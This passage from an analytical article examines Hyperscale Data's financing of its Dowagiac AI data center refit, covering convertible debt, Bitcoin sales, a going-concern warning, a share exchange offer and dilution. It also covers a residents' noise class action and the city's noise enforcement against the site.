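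Most of the cost of this financing comes from discounts rather than the low interest rate. With a 10% discount on the share price, Yorkville gets about $17.7 million of shares for cancelling $15,958,000 of debt. The company received $15.0 million, so it gives up about 18% more in shares than it got in cash, before any interest. The cost is probably a little higher because the discount applies to the lowest price of the week.

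Paying off the whole advance would take about 74 million shares at 21.53 cents, but almost 160 million at the 10-cent minimum. Yorkville can usually sell its shares immediately and has little reason to care about the price in 2030. Existing shareholders take most of the risk that the price falls.

The minimum price may also have prevented the company from repaying a debt in shares, as it had expected to. On 24 August, Hyperscale Data planned a **reverse split**, turning every five shares into one. The 10-cent minimum would then normally become 50 cents. By 19 November the shares had closed at about 15 cents, so Yorkville would have had no reason to take more of them at 50 cents. The company would need another way to repay any of the advance still outstanding at that point.

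### Turning Bitcoin into cash

On 24 June, the company held about $94.8 million in cash, restricted cash, Bitcoin and silver. A company can use restricted cash only for a stated purpose, such as securing a loan. The total was most of the $122.1 million the refit would need, but the company also had debts to repay and other businesses to run.

In July, Hyperscale Data sold about 100 Bitcoin and arranged a credit line secured by Bitcoin. Such a credit line lets a company borrow cash without selling its Bitcoin, but if the price falls far enough, the lender can demand more collateral or sell the coins.

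The company soon sold much more Bitcoin. Hyperscale Data (2026) announced that by 14 August it had raised about $43 million from roughly 685 Bitcoin and cut its debt by about $30 million. Paying off debt makes a company safer, but if the debt payments all came out of the Bitcoin money, about $13 million was left for everything else, including the refit.

On 1 November the company still had $34.1 million in cash and restricted cash and 211 Bitcoin worth about $16.5 million, according to Basis Desk's *Hyperscale Data Holds $50.6M in Bitcoin and Cash* (2026). It sold all 211 within a week. It received an average of about $67,000 per Bitcoin across all its sales since late July.

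This was a sharp change from June, when the company planned to use some of the ATM money to buy Bitcoin. It also means the company can't use the same source again, so the money for the rest of the refit will have to come from investors, lenders, the customer or the group's other businesses.

The reserve account seems never to have held close to $120 million. Even if the company had put all the cash and Bitcoin it held on 1 November into the account, and had made all its project payments from it, the total would have been $97.9 million. The real amount must have been lower, because the group also needed money for other things.

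### The search for a loan

On 12 October, Hyperscale Data (2026) cut the amount it could sell through the ATM offering by $200 million, which would leave a limit of $100 million. Sixteen days later it hired Newmark to arrange long-term debt for the Michigan data center, and stressed that the debt would be "non-dilutive". CoinLab reported that the company had suspended ATM sales by mid-November.

Hyperscale Data does not appear to have announced a loan from Newmark's search. Newmark has had less than six weeks to arrange one, which is a short time, so the search hasn't failed yet. But the company hired Newmark only days before November, when it had planned to start spending about $15 million a month on the refit.

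Newmark has arranged very large data center loans, including $975 million for a project in Northern Virginia, according to w.media's *Newmark secures US$ 975 million for a data center project*. The lender was Blue Owl, a large investment firm, and an investment-grade cloud company had leased the whole property long term. By contrast, lenders to the Dowagiac campus would have to assess a half-finished refit and a customer whose credit isn't publicly known.

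Skadden explains that lenders price permanent data center loans largely on the tenant's credit. The size of the loan that the June agreement could support can be roughly estimated. If ACS keeps 40% of $60 million in annual revenue after running costs, it would have $24 million a year for loan payments. A lender might want that cash to be at least 1.5 times the annual payments, which would limit them to $16 million. At 9% interest over ten years, those payments would support a loan of about $103 million.

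That would easily cover the remaining $74.8 million. If average revenue is closer to $38.5 million a year, as the size of the customer's deposit suggests, the same calculation gives about $66 million, which would fall short. Either way, the lender would probably want to see the halls working before lending. The company needs the money sooner, so it may have to accept a more expensive construction loan.

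For now, the company has borrowed through convertible financing, which investors can exchange for shares. It raised $15 million before costs in two rounds in November, and could raise up to $10 million more if it and the investors agree and shareholders approve. This money is quicker to get than a property loan, but it will dilute existing shareholders if the investors convert.

### The going-concern warning

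A company is a "going concern" if it can pay its debts as they fall due over the coming year. In the latest quarterly accounts, Hyperscale Data's management disclosed substantial doubt about whether the company can. Many companies survive such a warning by raising more money. But the June agreement didn't remove the doubt, even though it is expected to bring in $1.2 billion of revenue.

The company's cash and restricted cash on 1 November, the last Bitcoin sale and the November financing add up to about $65 million, while the remaining refit costs $74.8 million. The company would be about $10 million short even if it could use all of its restricted cash and spent nothing on its other debts and businesses.

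The group also has other costs. Quartr's *Hyperscale Data (GPUS) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) reports a net loss of $54.1 million for the first half of 2026. Day-to-day operations used much less cash than that, $9.9 million, because items such as a fall in the price of Bitcoin reduce profit without using cash. Investments used another $45.1 million. The company covered both by raising $70.8 million from investors and lenders.

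| Item from the accounts | Amount | Date or period |
|---|---|---|
| Cash, excluding restricted cash | $36.8 million | 30 June 2026 |
| Cash, excluding restricted cash | $17.3 million | 30 September 2026 |
| Net loss | $54.1 million | January–June 2026 |
| Interest expense | $6.5 million | January–March 2026 |
| Total liabilities | $188 million | 31 December 2025 |
| Accumulated losses | $735 million | 31 December 2025 |

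Cash fell by more than half between June and September, even though the company sold at least $43 million of Bitcoin over that period. The interest figure comes from Quartr's *Hyperscale Data (GPUS) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026). The figures for liabilities and accumulated losses come from the annual accounts on edgar.tools, a site that republishes company filings. Liabilities include unpaid bills and other obligations as well as loans, and the total has probably changed since the company started paying off debt in the summer.

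Management already knew about the funding gap in August, when it told investors that the company didn't have enough money for the next 12 months. By November the company had sold its Bitcoin and still didn't have enough for the next 12 months.

### Paying shareholders to give up their shares

On 20 November, the day after publishing its quarterly results, Hyperscale Data launched an offer, worth a stated $50 million, to exchange up to 192,308,000 of its ordinary shares for preferred stock and cash (Hyperscale Data, 2026). The exchange raises no money for the data center because it replaces one kind of share with another.

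Hyperscale Data first offered holders $2 in cash and one preferred share with a stated value of $24 for every 100 ordinary shares, or 26 cents per ordinary share. It has since raised the preferred share's stated value to $32, which brings the total to 34 cents, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperscale Data Raises Exchange-Offer Consideration to $0.34 Per Common Share* (2026). The offer closes on 18 December. The ordinary shares closed at 15.19 cents on 19 November, so the offer is more than twice the market price if the preferred share is worth its stated value.

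The preferred stock pays 12% a year, or $3.84 on each $32 share. It is cumulative, so missed dividends build up, and the company must pay them before ordinary shareholders get anything. But dividends don't start to build up for a year, and the company has to declare each one before paying it.

If holders exchange the maximum number of shares, the company will owe:

- 1,923,080 preferred shares × $32 = $61.5 million in stated value
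- $61.5 million × 12% = $7.4 million a year in dividends
- 1,923,080 × $2 = $3.8 million in cash now

The annual dividend would take almost a third of the $24 million that ACS might keep from the June agreement at a 40% margin. The $3.8 million equals about a week of refit spending at the planned rate.

A holder can't count on turning the 34 cents into cash, because the preferred stock isn't listed yet and its price will depend on how risky investors think the company is. If they want a 24% annual return, a preferred share that pays $3.84 a year after a first year without dividends is worth about $13. With the $2 in cash, the holder gets roughly $15 for 100 ordinary shares, almost exactly their market value in November. If investors would accept 13%, the package is worth about $28.

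The offer is hard to reconcile with the company's argument in June that ordinary shares were its cheapest source of capital because they carry no debt. Five months later, amid substantial doubt about its future, the company was offering to replace up to 192 million of those shares with preferred stock that carries a 12% dividend. Preferred stock isn't legally debt, since holders can't force a bankruptcy over a missed dividend, but it affects ordinary shareholders in much the same way.

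Ault and his affiliates are the most likely to gain control from the exchange. They don't intend to give up their shares, so their stake could rise from about 67.9% to 94.2%. The remaining outside shareholders would have almost no say, and they might find it harder to sell because fewer shares would be in circulation.

### How many new shares would it take?

At 26 cents a share, raising $100 million would take about 385 million new shares. How large that is depends on how many shares the company already has, and the reverse split makes older counts misleading. Hyperscale Data (2026) scheduled split-adjusted trading to start on 25 August. Share counts from before then need to be divided by five, and prices multiplied by five, to be comparable with recent figures.

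TipRanks reported 188.9 million ordinary shares in October 2025, equal to 37.8 million after the split. Google's stock page listed 679.9 million in late August 2026. That figure apparently wasn't adjusted for the split, which would make it 136 million.

The exchange offer allows a more recent estimate of the share count. If removing 192.3 million shares held by others raises Ault's stake from 67.9% to 94.2%, there must be about 690 million shares in total, with about 220 million held by outsiders. Ownership figures like this normally include shares that a holder has the right to acquire, so Ault's group may not yet hold all of the other 470 million.

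The 385 million new shares would therefore be about 1.7 times as many as outside investors now own. They would also cost buyers 26 cents each, which is well above the November market price. At 15.19 cents:

- $100 million would take about 658 million new shares.
- The remaining $74.8 million of refit costs would take about 492 million.

Selling that many shares would almost certainly push the price down further, so the company would have to sell even more. An ATM offering could have paid for a large part of the refit in June, but raising that much at November prices would leave the existing outside shareholders with a small fraction of the company.

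Much of that dilution has already happened. Outside investors alone now hold almost six times as many shares as the whole company had in October 2025, counted on the same basis. Someone who owned 1% then and has not bought more since owns less than 0.2% today.

The share price has also fallen, despite a one-day rally on the June announcement. The company offered to buy back shares in June at 21 cents, or $1.05 adjusted for the split, and the November closing price was 86% below that. Bitcoin and the group's losses also affect the price, so investors may not have changed their minds about the agreement. But the signed contract, reportedly worth $1.2 billion, hasn't made it easier for the company to raise money by selling shares.

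### Which revenue comes from the data center?

The group's third-quarter revenue of $44.8 million comes from all of its businesses, including defense, equipment rental, hotels and lending. Little or none of it comes from the June customer.

In a preliminary announcement, Hyperscale Data described the 84% revenue growth as "quarter over quarter", but that figure is growth from the same quarter of 2025, when revenue was $24.3 million. Revenue rose 29% from the previous quarter's $34.8 million. The SEC's 2023 findings about the company's earlier announcements and financial controls are a reason to check headline numbers like this against the accounts.

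Quartr attributes the second quarter's growth mainly to defense and blockchain. Hyperscale Data (2026) reported that "other revenue", largely from blockchain software, rose 647% in that quarter. That increase made up $2 million to $3 million of the total growth of about $9 million. Investors who saw a fast-growing "AI data center company" were therefore seeing growth that came partly from military equipment and software.

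Readers can follow the June agreement in the part of the quarterly accounts that divides revenue by business. Mining income from Dowagiac stopped in September, while colocation income should rise when the customer starts to pay. Total revenue could rise or fall for reasons unrelated to either change.

The company's forecast for 2027 has the same problem. Hyperscale Data expects revenue of $300 million to $350 million and adjusted EBITDA (a measure of profit before interest, tax and some other costs) of $60 million to $80 million. At a constant price, a full year of the June agreement would bring in $60 million, no more than a fifth of that revenue. If all 20 MW starts in April 2027, the agreement would bring in $45 million that year. Most of the forecast growth would have to come from other businesses, including some that the company plans to separate in 2027.

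### How long would the refit take to pay for itself?

The payback period depends mainly on ACS's operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs. Hyperscale Data hasn't published a margin for the June agreement, so this example uses 60% and 40%. The lower margin is more likely if the customer's fee includes electricity.

The example also has to count the profit ACS lost by closing the Bitcoin mine, which may be small. If the Dowagiac machines made up a thousandth of the world's Bitcoin mining, they would have earned about 164 Bitcoin a year, or $10 million at the average price the company got in its sales up to mid-August. But 30 MW of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $21 million a year, so the mine would have been profitable only if it paid less than half that price for power. An allowance of $3 million a year for lost profit is probably generous.

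If all 20 MW starts on 1 April 2027, seven months after mining stopped, ACS will have lost $1.75 million of mining profit, bringing the amount to recover to about $123.9 million. Revenue of $60 million a year at a 60% margin leaves $36 million, or $33 million after subtracting the $3 million a year that mining would have earned. At that rate, ACS would recover the $123.9 million in about 3.8 years.

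| Average revenue and treatment of financing | 60% margin | 40% margin |
|---|---|---|
| $60 million a year, no cost of capital | 3.8 years | 5.9 years |
| $60 million a year, capital costs 12% | 5.3 years | 10.9 years |
| $38.5 million a year, no cost of capital | 6.2 years | 10.0 years |
| $38.5 million a year, capital costs 12% | 11.9 years | Never |

The figures in the first row look good for a ten-year contract, but they leave out what the company has to pay for its capital. The 12% it is offering on the new preferred stock is a fair guide to that cost. At that rate, the refit pays for itself within the initial term only with both the higher revenue and the higher margin. In the worst case in the table, the annual profit doesn't cover the 12%.

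The $38.5 million estimate excludes electricity, so a 60% margin is more realistic for it than 40%. The customer's one-time fit-out payments could improve all of these results if they cover part of the $122.1 million. At the higher revenue, each $10 million from the customer would shorten the simple payback period by about four months at a 60% margin and six months at 40%.

Another six months of delay would push every payback date back by at least half a year. The company would lose only another $1.5 million in mining profit, but its cost of capital would rise by about $7 million if it had already spent the full $122.1 million. Delay is therefore most expensive near the end of the refit, when the company has spent almost all the money and ACS can't yet charge for the halls.

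## The neighbors' noise lawsuit and local rules

Two residents of Louise Avenue, the street beside the Dowagiac campus, sued ACS over noise on 26 May 2026, four weeks before ACS signed the June agreement. The city is separately trying to enforce its own noise limits against the site. Neither case appears to have held up the refit, but they could still cost several million dollars while the company is short of money. Noise is probably a bigger obstacle to the later expansion, which needs more equipment and new approvals.

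### What the residents allege

The case is *Valenzuela et al. v. Alliance Cloud Services*, number 1:26-cv-01694 in the federal court for the Western District of Michigan. The judge is Paul L. Maloney, according to Law360's *Valenzuela et al v. Alliance Cloud Services, LLC* (2026).

The plaintiffs, Lindy Valenzuela and John Valdes, want to represent all owners and renters living within one mile of the data center. Their lawyers, Sheets, Liddle and colleagues (2026), put the number of households in the hundreds in *Class Action Complaint and Jury Demand*. Watershed Voice's *Dowagiac residents hear update on class-action lawsuit against Hyperscale Data Inc* (2026), which covers a 30 June meeting between the lawyers and residents, gives a more precise figure of about 1,300.

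The plaintiffs claim private nuisance, public nuisance and negligence. A private nuisance is an unreasonable interference with people's use of their own homes. A public nuisance harms the community at large, and private plaintiffs can sue over it only if they have suffered in a way the general public has not. The plaintiffs cite lower property values as that harm. They also allege that ACS was negligent because it failed to install adequate soundproofing, barriers and low-noise cooling. No court is known to have found that ACS did anything wrong.

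The plaintiffs want damages, their legal fees and an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. They don't explicitly ask the court to close the data center. Steven Liddle, one of their lawyers, has said the case seeks damages and improvement measures, according to ABC57's *Dowagiac residents seek class action over noise from hyperscale data center*.

ACS is the only defendant, although some coverage, including *Residents In Michigan Are Suing A Data Center Over Noise Pollution* (Mogg, 2026), names Hyperscale Data instead. If the residents win, they can collect from ACS, but they would need a further legal argument to collect from its parent.

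News reports also differ on when the noise began. The company was mining Bitcoin in the building by March 2021, but the plaintiffs' lawyers say the data center has operated since March 2022. In WXYZ's *Neighbors say noise from Michigan data center is 24/7* (2026), neighbors said the noise became constant in 2024. These dates are compatible if the noise increased as the mining operation grew.

The date the harm began could decide part of the case. Michigan generally gives people three years to sue over damage to property, and its courts have rejected the idea that a continuing nuisance restarts that period every day. ACS can argue that the residents sued too late for at least some of their claims if the harm began in 2022, but they sued in time if the serious noise began in 2024.

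### How loud was the site?

The decibel scale is logarithmic, so an increase of 10 decibels means ten times the sound power, though most people hear it as about twice as loud. Noise rules usually use A-weighted decibels (dBA), which give less weight to low-pitched sounds because human ears are less sensitive to them.

Dowagiac adopted its first industrial noise limits in March 2026. In residential districts, the limit is 65 dBA from 7:01 a.m. to 10 p.m. and 55 dBA overnight. A data center runs all night, so the overnight limit is harder to meet, although cooler night air helps.

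Residents have reportedly measured 50 to 62 decibels, but this range is unconfirmed. The complaint includes no readings from the site, only a general estimate that data centers without adequate noise controls can exceed 48 to 60 dBA in the surrounding community. The city doesn't appear to have published its readings.

If the reported range is right, the site was within the daytime limit. *The Hum Next Door*, an article by Boring for a property brokerage, also describes the site as allegedly below that limit. At night, 62 dBA would be 7 decibels over the limit, or about five times the permitted sound power.

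| Difference | Ratio of sound power | Example at Dowagiac |
|---|---|---|
| 3 decibels | 2 | All the miners running, compared with half of them |
| 10 decibels | 10 | The daytime limit, compared with the night limit |
| 12 decibels | 16 | The loudest reported reading, compared with the quietest |
| 25 decibels | About 310 | Noise at 300 feet, compared with one mile |

The last row is a problem for the proposed class. Sound from a compact source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so 62 dBA at 300 feet would be about 37 dBA a mile away, even without trees or buildings to block it. Many streets are louder than that at night. ACS can argue that people a mile away don't have the same claim as people on Louise Avenue, and the judge could shrink or divide the class.

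A site can also meet the city's noise limits and still bother people. Neighbors described a high-pitched whine to WXYZ, and a steady tone tends to annoy people more than ordinary traffic noise at the same sound level.

The US Environmental Protection Agency has a stricter guideline for homes, a day-night average of 55 decibels. Justified DataPower's *Raylan Data Center Noise Modeling* (2026), a study for another data center, explains that this average adds 10 decibels to night noise because people are more sensitive to it then. A constant 55 dBA works out to about 61 decibels on that scale. The guideline isn't a legal limit, but the residents' lawyers could use it to argue that the city's limit is too high.

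### The city's enforcement case

The reported fines are harder to confirm than the coverage suggests. WXYZ reported that, according to city manager Kevin Anderson, the city had fined Hyperscale Data. But Watershed Voice reported that at the July council meeting Anderson spoke of violation notices, which the company had immediately challenged and which were in litigation. No city or court record confirming a fine or its amount seems to be publicly available. It is safer to say that the city has cited the site for violations than that anyone has paid a fine.

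Hyperscale Data disputes the city's readings and method. On 10 August the council unanimously approved $10,000 for its lawyers to hire a certified sound engineer, according to Watershed Voice's *Dowagiac council approves $10K for sound study at data center* (2026). The study was meant to support the city's case.

The engineer had little time to measure the noise. ACS switched off the last miners on 1 September, three weeks after the vote, and a neighbor said it had been turning the mine on and off for two or three weeks before that. By September, an engineer could no longer measure the noise described in the original notices. The city does not appear to have published any results, so its case may depend on readings the company disputes.

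The city may also have only a short period of noise to prosecute. In late May, the residents' lawyers wrote that the new limits "will prohibit" louder noise, which suggests the limits had not yet taken effect.

A win in either the city's case or the residents' case wouldn't settle the other. Laura Sheets, the residents' lead lawyer, told WXYZ that noise can be a nuisance whether or not it breaks a local code. A confirmed code violation would still be useful evidence for the residents.

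### How the company has responded

ACS obtained an extension until 24 July to respond to the lawsuit, either by denying the claims or by asking the judge to dismiss them. No news outlet appears to have reported which it did. Hyperscale Data did not respond to a request for comment when the residents sued, according to States Newsroom's *Federal class-action lawsuit filed over Dowagiac data center noise* (2026).

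The company has been more conciliatory in public. It told WXYZ in July that it took residents' concerns seriously and intended to "help reduce overall sound levels in the area" by moving from mining to AI and robotics. About half of the mining equipment was already off by then. If the machines were equally loud, that would have cut the noise by only about 3 decibels, a small change to the ear.

Horne told residents that cooling was the main source of the noise, according to ABC57's *Hyperscale CEO hears residents concerns over expanding Dowagiac Data Center*. The mining hall's wall on the Louise Avenue side was open to let outside air flow over the machines, and Horne promised to seal it. Watershed Voice reported a promise of a permanent wall on the same side, which may be the same work. The company doesn't appear to have announced that the wall is finished.

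Horne also said that sound engineers hired by the company had temporarily turned the miners off and found that noise levels were still close to the city's limits. He suggested that other sources contribute to the noise in the area. High background noise could help ACS dispute the violations, but it would also make the AI project harder. If the background level at night is 54 dBA, new equipment could add only about 48 dBA before the total passed 55 dBA. The company does not appear to have published the readings.

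Hyperscale Data has also offered to buy nearby homes at fair market value and pay moving costs. A company representative went door to door on Louise Avenue and apologized that the company had been a bad neighbor. At an assumed $150,000 each, the street's thirty or so homes would cost about $4.5 million, less than 4% of what the refit would cost. A healthy company might be able to afford that, but Hyperscale Data is already struggling to pay for the refit.

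Few residents seem eager to sell. Gerald Dodd, who lives on the street, said he would want more than three times what his property is worth. Liddle advised residents to get several independent appraisals. A price based on "fair market value" could shortchange a seller if the appraiser considers what buyers will pay for a house next to a noisy data center.

A sale wouldn't necessarily end the seller's part in the lawsuit, because the proposed class includes people who lived in the area at any time during the period the case covers. The company would probably want sellers to give up their claims. News outlets don't appear to have reported a completed purchase, but county deed records would show one.

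### Will the AI halls be quieter?

The noise stopped when the mining stopped. In ABC57's *Bitcoin mining ceases at Dowagiac data center, consistent humming no longer heard*, a neighbor, Ami File, said she could hear the birds again. But the new halls weren't running then, so the quiet shows only that the mining had caused the noise. Horne could not say how loud the AI operation would be.

The noise should decrease. Small fans inside thousands of mining machines have to spin fast, and the open wall let the sound out. Liquid cooling can carry the heat to larger, slower fans outdoors. As a rule of thumb, a fan running 20% slower makes about 5 decibels less noise. Doubling the number of fans would add 3 decibels, so the result would still be quieter. Closing the wall should also help.

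The customer's 20 MW of computers will give off about 70% as much heat as 28 MW of miners. With the same kind of fans, that would cut the noise by only 1.5 decibels, so almost all of the improvement has to come from quieter equipment and where ACS puts it. Outdoor coolers on the Louise Avenue side could undo much of the benefit of the sealed wall. Backup generators would add noise during tests and power failures.

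When Hyperscale Data (2026) announced the end of mining, it didn't mention the type of cooling or its expected noise level. The most useful document would be an acoustic study that predicts the noise at the nearest homes on a hot night with all 20 MW running. ACS doesn't appear to have published one.

Microsoft traced a hum at its AI data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, to cooling fans running at high speed during start-up (*Update on our investigation of humming sound at our Mount Pleasant datacenter*). The site met the local noise limits, but the tone traveled farther than Microsoft had expected. *Data center noise lawsuits test limits of local ordinances* (Freedman, 2026) reported that residents there have also sued. Dowagiac could have a similar problem during commissioning, when engineers run the cooling at full power.

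### What the lawsuit could cost

As of 5 December 2026, no ruling on dismissal or on the proposed class appears to be public. At the end of June, the residents' lawyers expected those steps to take another six to nine months, so a decision could come between now and the end of March 2027. They said the whole case could take up to four years. Readers can follow it by case number on PACER, the federal courts' online records system.

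The plaintiffs give no total for damages. They claim more than $5 million is at stake, but that is the minimum for bringing this kind of class action in federal court, so it isn't an estimate.

Suppose all 1,300 households stay in the class and homes are worth an average of $150,000:

- If each household gets $100 a month for 30 months of noise, the total is $3.9 million.
- If each home has permanently lost 10% of its value, the total is $19.5 million.

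The lower figure may be closer now that the mine is off. Courts usually award permanent loss of value when a nuisance can't be fixed, and the plaintiffs say ACS could fix this one with ordinary care. If the new halls are loud, the higher figure is more plausible. The second example is also too high because the class includes renters, who don't own their homes.

At a constant price, $3.9 million is less than one month of the customer's fees for the full 20 MW, and $19.5 million is about four months. ACS could afford either amount over several years if the halls are working and the customer is paying, but neither would be easy to pay today. A settlement could come sooner than a verdict, but there is little evidence for estimating its size. WilmerHale's *Data Centers in Court* (2026) describes a $20.5 million settlement in Oregon as the clearest recovery of its type so far, but that case was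 about polluted groundwater.

An injunction could affect the project more directly. A judge would probably start by ordering noise controls, such as barriers, silencers or slower fans. Spending an extra $5 million on them would raise the cost of the refit by about 4%. A limit on cooling at night would be worse, because the customer expects full power around the clock. At $250 per kilowatt-month, ACS would lose $500,000 a month if it couldn't deliver 2 MW, before any service credits.

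A court is unlikely to stop the refit before it is finished. The plaintiffs didn't ask for a temporary order in their complaint, and ACS can now argue that the noise they complained about has ended. If a court did stop the work for long enough, the customer might be able to terminate the agreement.

The lawsuit also complicates the company's attempts to borrow against the data center or sell it. Boring argues that lenders now treat noise studies as part of the approval record for a data center. A buyer of ACS would take on the lawsuit. A buyer of only the building might avoid the old claims, but would still have to keep the new equipment quiet.

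### Permits, zoning and a moratorium

A moratorium, a temporary ban on new approvals, looks unlikely. The city council rejected a petition for one and voted instead to review its industrial zoning and noise rules, according to ABC57's *Dowagiac City Council denies a petition for a Moratorium*. Mayor Bakeman argued in July that moratoriums are for cities without rules to regulate a problem, and that Dowagiac has a noise ordinance.

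| Local or state rule | Effect on the 20 MW refit | Effect on the later expansion |
|---|---|---|
| City noise limits | Apply to the new cooling and generators | Apply to all equipment on the site combined, or to each source, depending on the ordinance's wording |
| Construction permits | ACS needs them for electrical and mechanical work | ACS needs new ones |
| State air permit | Probably necessary for large backup generators | Necessary for 40 MW of gas generators |
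| City zoning | New rules generally can't end an existing lawful use | New rules could restrict buildings, power equipment or land use |
| Moratorium, if the council changed its mind | Probably little effect on work already approved | Could block applications until it ended |

The refit has an advantage because it is inside an industrial building that already houses a data center. If ACS has its construction permits, the city would find it hard to stop the work only because residents dislike it.

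The expansion is at much greater risk. The company doesn't appear to have applied for the approvals it needs, so the council can still change its rules before the company applies. In his April letter, Bakeman told the company that its conduct had "eroded our confidence", which is unusually harsh language for a mayor to use with a large local investor.

The gas generators would make the noise limit especially hard to meet because, unlike backup generators, they would run day and night, close to the same homes. If the AI halls alone reached 53 dBA at the nearest house, equally loud generators would bring the total to 56, which would exceed the night limit if the city counts them together. Using quieter generators or placing them farther away could solve this, but Horne has promised to keep the adjoining woodland, the obvious place to put them, as a buffer.
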